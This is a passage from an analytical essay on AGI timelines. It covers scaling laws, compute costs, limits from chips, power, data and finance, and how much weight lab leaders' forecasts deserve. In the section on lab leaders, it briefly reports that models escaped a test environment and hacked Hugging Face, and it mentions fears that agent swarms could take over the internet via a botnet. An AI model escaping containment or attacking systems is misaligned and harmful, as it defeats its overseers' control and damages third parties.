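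Such forecasts work better for averages than for single skills. In 2024 David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI, extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large collection of tasks, but by 18 points for individual tasks. Ho and colleagues, drawing on his work, note that prediction is especially hard before a score reaches the steep part of its curve. Abilities that models still lack are at that stage, including those they would need to run a research programme.

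### The curve for reinforcement learning

Studies of reinforcement learning usually plot the share of problems a model solves, so their curves describe ability more directly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such a study, a GPU-hour being one processor running for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. An S-shaped curve fitted the results:

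R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half / C)^k)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_half is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 61%, with k equal to 1. It reaches about 41% at C_half, 57% with ten times that compute, and just under 61% with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 17 points, and the next adds about 3.

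Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. That is impressive for a process known to be unstable, but the prediction only covered a doubling of compute, whereas the pretraining laws cover many orders of magnitude.

The ceiling also depends on the training method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. A larger pretrained model helps too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this work, reports that a much larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A plateau is therefore a limit of one method and one starting model, and forecasters cannot use the curve to predict future improvements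 in either.

Researchers also disagree about the curve's shape. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies find gains levelling off, while others find that loss falls as a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an S-curve with a formula in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model almost equally well.

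The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and coding levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Training on mathematics also affected performance in other subjects unpredictably, often in opposite directions for models from two families.

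Cheng and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. After this training, models usually solved more math problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, which suggests they had dropped approaches that occasionally worked. On a puzzle called BoxNet, though, training raised the first-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

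They also counted the different approaches that models took to each question. The average number per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after it, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these approaches may be new, while others may be too rare to show up in 16 attempts.

### What reinforcement learning costs

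The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known estimate of how much compute this kind of scaling takes. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A hundred times more compute at answer time raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training. A later chart for o3 showed a roughly similar rate, with scores rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

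He then estimated what it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggested that this had about the same effect as using 1,000 times more compute at answer time. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answer-time compute does, matching the jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

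| Where the extra compute goes | AIME score from 20% to 80% | A jump like GPT-3 to GPT-4 | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 100 times | once per model |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | once per model |
| Answering | 100 times | 1,000 times | for every answer |

This difference arises mainly because pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it only a single grade for a long attempt. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

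The first increases in reinforcement learning compute were cheap because they started from a small base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought labs might be able to afford one more tenfold increase, after which further gains would be expensive.

Ord's comparison of slopes is fairly well supported, at least for competition mathematics, although OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 charts. His million-fold estimate is much weaker because it multiplies several rough conversions. It also holds the training method fixed, whereas Khatri and colleagues showed that better methods can raise the ceiling on performance or reach it with less compute. METR's time horizons were still growing at the fast pace a year after Ord wrote, so the slowdown he expected had not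 clearly arrived. But those gains could have come from the last affordable increase in compute, or from better methods.

### More compute at answer time

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated cyberattacks. In one, a model had to complete up to 32 steps to break into a company network. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the compute available to a model was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

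Newer models also completed more steps with the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, so using more tokens per attempt can't explain all the progress. The institute later found that newer models gain more from extra compute across several kinds of work, so a test with a fixed budget may understate how quickly they are improving. The Decoder reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and that about 8% of cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million.

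In other tests, the gains from extra compute run out. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that their accuracy levelled off much sooner on easy mathematics than on hard problems. Extra compute did not help with problems that were beyond a model's ability. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two models with 32 billion parameters did best on AIME problems with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse with more.

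The type of task probably explains part of this contrast. An agent attacking a network learns something from every command it tries, so a longer attempt gives it more information, while a model working on a competition problem has only its own reasoning. METR points out that a model has no single "best" score where scores never level off. A result on such a task means little without the budget used to get it.

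Costs also rise much faster than they appear to on the usual charts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that these charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means that each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. If raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the compute, the first 30 points take ten times the compute and the next 30 take ten times as much again. A developer can spread the cost of training over billions of answers, but someone has to pay for the extra inference compute with every answer.

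People disagree about whether this makes time horizons misleading. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to divide the cost of an AI agent's work by the hours a person would need for it. At the limit of its abilities, o3 cost about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but warns that the prices for OpenAI's models are estimates.

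The figures are probably also too high because Ord divides the budget on METR's chart by the model's 50% horizon. The budget has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks that the model solves, which are longer than that horizon. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that agents naturally use more compute on larger jobs, as people use more hours. It concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending. The UK AISI's results at a fixed budget support this for cyberattacks.

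### Evidence that the curves still hold

There is little public evidence about whether the largest pretraining runs of 2026 followed the scaling-law curve. An outsider would need a model's size, the amount of training text and the final loss to check, and companies often keep these secret. Developers may also deliberately accept a higher loss than their training budget could achieve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run.

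The direct evidence therefore comes mostly from the companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) described the company's new model as being on a "predictable and efficient scaling trajectory". Meta had fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new training method could match the capability of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It also reported that reinforcement learning brought steady gains, including on tasks the model had not trained on.

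The result for small models is good evidence that Meta's method had become more efficient, but it doesn't show that its largest run reached the loss the scaling law predicted. Meta also chose which charts to publish and had an obvious interest in showing investors and customers that its spending would pay off.

OpenAI provided stronger evidence in 2023, when it published its prediction of GPT-4's final loss alongside the result. It had made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A comparable disclosure for a 2026 model would show whether the curve still holds at the largest scale.

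Epoch's capability index and METR's time horizons kept rising through November 2026, but these independent tests can't show whether pretraining was still helping, because better training methods and more reinforcement learning could have produced the gains. Ord wrote in 2025 that the scaling of pretraining had stalled. If companies had only stopped enlarging pretraining runs, the scaling law could still be accurate even though scaling contributed little to progress.

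Even firm proof that the curve holds would be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. Kaplan and colleagues found the pattern in models that could barely write a coherent page, and it could easily continue whether AGI is near or far off. Suppose the chance that the curve holds through 2027 is 95% if AGI is near and 85% if it is not. Seeing it hold would multiply the odds of short timelines by only about 1.1, while seeing it break would divide them by three.

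## Whether scaling can continue long enough

A scaling law relates a model's error to the compute spent on training it, and contains no date. To get from the law to a forecast of AGI, a forecaster needs four more premises:

1. The law goes on holding for training runs larger than any so far.
2. Developers can keep increasing the inputs, mainly chips, electricity, data and money.
3. The lower loss brings the abilities that matter, including those that are hard to test.
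4. Those abilities arrive before growth in the inputs slows.

There is fairly good evidence that the scaling law holds, but poor evidence that lower loss gives models research judgment. The supply of inputs for scaling is easier to study, because companies have to report much of what they spend and borrow.

Suppose training compute grows 4.5 times a year for four years. The total increase is 4.5⁴, or about 410 times. With the exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the share of today's reducible loss that remains is

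410^−0.154 ≈ 0.40

With the corrected exponent of 0.178, the remaining loss is 34%. If growth drops to 2.5 times a year after the first two years, compute rises 127-fold instead of 410-fold. The remaining loss is then 47%, not far above the 40% without the slowdown, and developers reach the 410-fold mark about 15 months late. So if AGI needs roughly a 410-fold increase, a moderate slowdown would delay it by about a year, and by longer if it needs far more compute.

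### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year. Together, these two trends would increase compute by a factor of about 5.2 a year, so rising budgets explain most of the growth.

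The average may not describe 2026 well. The largest training run with a public estimate is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Total spending is better documented. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, and estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But that money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so it sets only a loose limit on the size of a training run.

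Better software adds to the gains from more chips. Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability, and multiply that gain by actual training compute to get effective compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, effective compute doubles with the same chips.

The rate of software progress is not known precisely. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at about 3× a year, from the falling price of running models at a given benchmark score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, of roughly 3× and 4× a year. Their agreement is limited evidence, because the cost of running a model and the cost of training one can fall at different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with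 AI risk, reaches its much higher figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Epoch's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The table combines that interval with fivefold growth in training compute.

| Software gain per year | Effective compute per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 10× | 10,000 times |
| 3× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 15× | about 51,000 times |
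| 10× (Epoch's best guess) | 50× | about 6 million times |
| 50× (high end) | 250× | about 4 billion times |

Uncertainty about software is far larger than any plausible disagreement about chips. An estimate that AGI needs a million times more effective compute therefore does little to narrow down the year it would arrive.

Software progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. At 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it needed 26 times less. Extrapolated to 10²³ operations, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size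 and training text accounts for most of the rest.

On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a couple of ideas that helped more as training runs grew, so slower growth in compute would slow software progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest figure depends on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch thinks better training data may explain most of the gains instead. If so, software progress might still make up for a shortage of chips, because developers could go on improving data without larger runs.

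### Chips, power and construction

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster by taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By then, the two companies together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute.

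If the two companies' compute keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share of the world's compute will rise by a factor of 1.6 each year. They would be using all of it by mid-2029 if their share starts at 20%, or by early 2030 if it starts at 15%. Their growth would have to slow well before then, because Google, Meta and other buyers also want chips.

After that point, fourfold growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to rise 2.7-fold every year, even if chips kept improving at their past rate. Epoch treats $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the world's output, as plausible for 2027. Spending would then have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is hard to imagine unless AI had already transformed the economy.

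Analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies ("hyperscalers") to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it reaching $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending were flat, the compute these companies buy each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. Forecasts for distant years are unreliable, though. Even within 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports, four of these companies raised their planned capital spending for the year from about $640 billion in January to between $720 and $740 billion by October.

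The picture is similar for electricity. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Tripling every year would take it to 154 GW by the end of 2029, about a third of the United States' average electricity use. The consultancy McKinsey projects nearly the same figure, 156 GW, for data centre demand in 2030, as The Information reports. OpenAI forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its growth is already slowing to about 2.5-fold a year. More efficient chips partly offset this slowdown.

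A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large ones that will open by the end of 2028 must already be planned or under construction. Forecasts of compute for the next two years are therefore fairly reliable. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate, the computing power of the largest single site grows about 2.2-fold a year, so training runs could grow faster only by linking several sites or training for longer.

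Training for longer will soon stop helping. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because a run started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake them. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster.

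Serving customers requires the same chips as training. Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the number of tokens the world's hardware could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Because of this shortage, investors can expect buyers for new capacity, but a company also gives up more revenue for every chip it keeps for training.

### Data

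The stock of high-quality public text is about 300 trillion tokens, and developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to Epoch estimates that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The scaling laws allow a rough check on those dates:

1. At six operations per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, a run on D tokens uses 6 × (D / 20) × D operations, or 0.3 D².
2. With D at 300 trillion, the compute is 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations.
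3. That is 54 times the estimate for Grok 4.
4. At fivefold growth a year, runs reach this size about two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028.

The date when training text would run out depends heavily on how developers use it. If they could train on each text four times with little loss, the usable compute would rise 16-fold and the limit would come 1.7 years later. Companies that train small models on extra text would reach the limit sooner.

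Running out of text would also matter less than it once seemed, because a model's successful attempts during reinforcement learning can be used to train the next model. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated workplaces and other environments where models practise. Tasks then become the scarce resource instead of text, and they are easiest to supply where a program can check the result. So a shortage of data is more likely to widen the gap between models' abilities in mathematics and in open-ended research than to stop progress in both.

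### Finance

A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their expected total for 2026 at nearly three times the 2024 total.

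These companies could long pay for data centres from their ordinary income, but that is ending. Their free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Epoch AI found that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70% a year and their cash from operations 23%, rates at which spending would equal cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

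If those two rates continued, the companies would have to find 28% of their capital spending elsewhere one year after the lines cross, and 48% after two years. They could draw on savings or sell shares, but so far they have mostly borrowed.

The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all borrowing by highly rated companies. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimates these companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, over five times what the four largest will spend this year. The Bank warned in November that such commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and that trouble in one market could spread to others. In the week before its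 report, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices partly recovered.

Epoch AI has argued the opposite, at least for the near term. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt covered by that promise, and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it didn't cover.

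These loans are good evidence that a leading laboratory can borrow several times its revenue while investors are optimistic, but they are little guide to what would happen in a downturn. The guarantors, Broadcom and Google (which guarantees some of the rent on the buildings), also profit from the boom, so a fall in AI revenue would hurt them and the borrower together. The Bank of England is worried about this kind of interconnection.

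Revenue will probably determine whether scaling can continue long enough. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times its level of about $9 billion when the year began, and above its compute bill in the autumn. If such growth continues, lenders have little reason to stop lending. A year of disappointing sales could halt new projects within months, though sites under construction would keep adding compute for a year or two.

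Funding could limit scaling earliest and most suddenly, while chips and electricity are more likely to slow it gradually around 2028 to 2030. Progress would continue during a slowdown, because companies could still add chips each year at constant spending and researchers could still improve methods on the hardware they had.

### Why the next few years would matter most

Some forecasters think these limits make AGI more likely in the next few years than in the years after them. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, they argue, so the chance of reaching that threshold in a given year depends on how much effective compute increases that year, and it is currently growing unusually fast.

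Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 factors of ten of effective compute. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year (1.18 factors of ten) through 2030, then threefold a year (0.48 factors of ten).

| Period | Factors of ten covered | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 4.7 | 39% |
| 2031 to 2034 | 1.9 | 16% |

The median date in this example is late 2033. If 2030 ends without AGI, 7.3 factors of ten remain, and at the slower rate the median moves to the second half of 2038. Four years without AGI would thus push the median back by about five years. Someone who accepts the argument now should be ready to lengthen their timeline considerably if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the decade, instead of predicting each year that it is five years away.

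The argument raises the probability that AGI will arrive soon, but it does not show that this probability is high. If the threshold could lie anywhere in the next 30 factors of ten, the chance of reaching it from 2027 to 2030 falls to 16%, even though those years remain the most likely. Choosing between 12 and 30 requires evidence about how far current models are from AGI, which neither scaling laws nor benchmark trends provide.

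The argument also assumes that compute is the main constraint on AGI. If AGI instead requires an idea that a small team could test on modest hardware, the end of rapid scaling would change the odds much less, and AGI could arrive while spending was flat.

### The case that scaling is not enough

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

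The result depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model only six months earlier, and some respondents were probably thinking of larger models trained to predict text. Most short-timeline forecasters would agree that pretraining alone is insufficient. AI researchers have also been poor at predicting recent progress, as their median date of about 2054 for solving a Millennium Prize problem suggests. The survey is some evidence that today's methods lack something, but much weaker evidence about how long the field will take to find it.

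Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that he doubted a hundred times more scale would transform what AI can do, and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who learn a new skill from much less experience. He clarified shortly afterwards that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

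Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds a position in between. In late 2025 and early 2026 he said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and that models lacked several abilities, including learning continually after training, planning over long periods, and performing consistently across tasks. He also wanted to push scaling as far as possible, because he thought it would be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it.

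Defenders of scaling reply that new methods have so far arrived alongside it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had little success with language models until pretraining had made them good enough to get some answers right, which the training could then reward. Epoch AI surveyed past advances and similarly concluded that the largest ones could not simply be scaled up from small versions, and that researchers needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate them. If so, a company that buys more chips also becomes more likely to find the next breakthrough.

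Reasoning models are evidence for both sides. Sceptics who said in early 2024 that larger text predictors would not be enough were probably right. But the companies building those predictors developed the missing method, training models to reason, within the year, and Epoch's capability index has risen faster since.

Results since Sutskever's interview count against the strongest reading of his view. Within a year, and with far less than a hundredfold increase in compute, AI nearly saturated FrontierMath and proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His narrower claim about generalisation has held up much better. The weaknesses models showed on Epoch's office tasks and in EBR-bench are largely failures to learn from a few examples or attempts.

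Models have improved more on some items in Hassabis's list than on others. Those that complete week-long software tasks have clearly improved at planning, at least where they can check their work along the way. Progress on consistency is less clear, since the same model can prove a hard theorem and misread its own failed experiment. Continual learning remains the best candidate for a missing breakthrough, and none of the results in mathematics required it.

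AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a breakthrough. If major new methods arrive at random, once every three years on average, the chance of getting at least one within five years is 81%, at least two 50%, and at least three 23%. So needing Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs is compatible with short timelines, but needing more mostly is not. The assumed rate is the weak point, because it is based on a handful of past successes. Those advances happened to be within reach, and a breakthrough that AGI needs may be harder to find.

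## What lab leaders say, and when their word is evidence

Most forecasters have to rely on published test scores, chip sales and company accounts. Leaders of the top labs also see their companies' unreleased models and measurements, and most of them say that AGI, or something close to it, could arrive within a few years.

### The current statements

The leaders mean different things by AGI, and some avoid the term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay, he described this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reserves AGI for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, usually talks about AI that is smarter than any human.

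In June 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 collected dates from these three men in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). The table adds OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and a prominent dissenter, Yann LeCun.

| Speaker | Made or reported | Date given | What should arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2026 | 2026 | AI smarter than any human |
| Amodei | June 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | "powerful AI" |
| Hassabis | March 2026 | around 2030 at the earliest | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |
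| Altman | August 2026 | end of 2026 | an internal system that he would call AGI |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | March 2028 | AI that does a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff |
| LeCun | March 2025 | not within two years | human-level AI from larger language models |

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made his statement. He thinks human-level AI needs a different design and a lot of basic research. He has since left Meta and founded a company to pursue that design.

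Altman has made the boldest claims. In July he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The article defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. In August he told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

This is hard to reconcile with the plan that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published in June. In it, OpenAI states its "internal belief" that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. A system that matched skilled humans at most intellectual work would match many researchers too. If OpenAI had one by December 2026, it should not need another 15 months to hand over a significant fraction of its research, unless the system were extremely expensive to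 run. Altman probably uses "AGI" for something well short of an automated researcher, so the March 2028 date is more useful to forecasters.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He gives no date for powerful AI, but he does make one short-range forecast. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

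### Why insiders might know more

The case for giving these statements weight has three steps:

1. Leaders see new models before the public does, along with internal measurements and the effect of the models on their own staff.
2. What they see bears on how soon AGI will arrive.
3. They understand it and report it sincerely, so their confidence reveals something about facts that outsiders lack.

Lab leaders have private information. From August to October 2026, METR's evaluators examined internal evidence at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and measurements from training. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that one of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most employees. An outsider who follows only public launches would not know that the company was already using a stronger model.

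But this private information concerns only the next model or two. Suppose internal models are six months ahead of public ones. Epoch AI's capability index rises about 15 points a year, so an insider would have seen seven or eight points of progress that outsiders have not, which is about half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. That helps a lot in predicting next spring's products but only a little in predicting 2030, because insiders and outsiders both have to extrapolate that far ahead. Amodei's claim about the summer therefore relies on private knowledge far more than Hassabis's date does.

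Lab leaders can also misread the evidence they see. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's recent speed-up was due to AI. Leaders have been wrong before. Musk said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he now says 2026.

### When a confident statement tells us nothing

Sceptics object that the heads of AI companies would say AGI was near whether it was or not. If so, their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a forecaster should ignore them.

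How much truth there is in this objection matters more than whether it is true at all. Suppose a leader reports what the internal evidence suggests with probability *h*, and otherwise says AGI is near regardless. Suppose too that the internal evidence points to an early date 80% of the time if AGI is near, and 20% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio for a statement that AGI is near is then

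(0.8*h* + 1 − *h*) / (0.2*h* + 1 − *h*)

The table shows the effect on someone who starts with a 20% probability of short timelines. The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that the leader reports the evidence (*h*) | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 20% | 1.14 | 22% |
| 0% | 1.0 | 20% |

Even a leader who is honest half the time provides only weak evidence, because so many of the confident statements would have come anyway.

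In this model, only a leader who is reporting the evidence would say that AGI is *not* near, so the likelihood ratio for that statement is 0.2*h* / 0.8*h*, or 0.25, however small *h* is. Hearing it would cut the forecaster's probability from 20% to 6%. People should therefore give more weight to the head of an AI company when he gives a later date than his rivals or admits that something is missing. Hassabis has done both, since he gives 2030 as an early date and thinks AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He may also have less reason to exaggerate, because Google can pay for much of his research from its other businesses.

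LeCun's word adds no weight to his sceptical arguments. His company needs investors who believe that language models are a dead end, so he would probably say so whatever the latest results showed. His arguments may still be right, but readers have to judge them on their merits, as they would an anonymous critic's.

### Money, staff and rules

The most obvious reason for lab leaders to sound confident is that they need investment. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Anthropic amended its share-offering document in the autumn, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Investors will finance such a company only if they expect its revenue to multiply, which requires much more capable AI.

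The commitments are also evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. Signing contracts on this scale would be reckless if they privately expected progress to stall, even though investors and suppliers would share the losses. But the commitments do little to show that the leaders are right.

Critics also point to timing. 新智元 notes that OpenAI published its June plan on the day it confirmed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing, and that Altman first discussed the 2028 goal publicly on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a similar sequence at Anthropic, which raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be becoming too dangerous to keep building.

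The timing of these announcements is weak evidence that they were meant to help sell shares. Both companies publish something important almost every week, so a few announcements would fall close to a financial milestone by chance. A warning about danger may also put investors off, although it advertises how powerful the product is.

Confidence and caution help with recruitment too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. He presents this as a way to improve the whole industry, and it may well be. But hiring better staff can also make up for some of what a company loses by acting cautiously, which matters for interpreting Anthropic's later actions.

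Leaders who say that AGI is near can also expect a larger role in writing the rules. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But the leaders do not all want the same rules or describe the same future. Altman called some of the visions presented by other companies "quite terrifying", while describing the singularity as hugely positive for the world.

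Rival lab leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is but agree that progress is fast. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests differed, because they all gain when investors expect rapid progress.

### People who already believed

Lab leaders' confidence can be uninformative even if they are honest, because few people would found a company to build AGI, or spend decades running one, if they thought AGI was a century away. Amodei writes that he entered the field in 2014, long before any current model existed, because the progress he had seen convinced him that AI would eventually be the best way to speed up biomedical research.

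In a field with thousands of researchers, some will always expect AGI soon, and those people are the most likely to start AGI companies. A poll of founders would therefore show near-unanimous optimism whether AGI was five or fifty years away. The same selection affects hiring, and LeCun's company presumably attracts people who share his doubts.

Selection can explain why founders held a belief when they started, but it can't easily explain why they later changed their minds.

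### Dates, definitions and changes of mind

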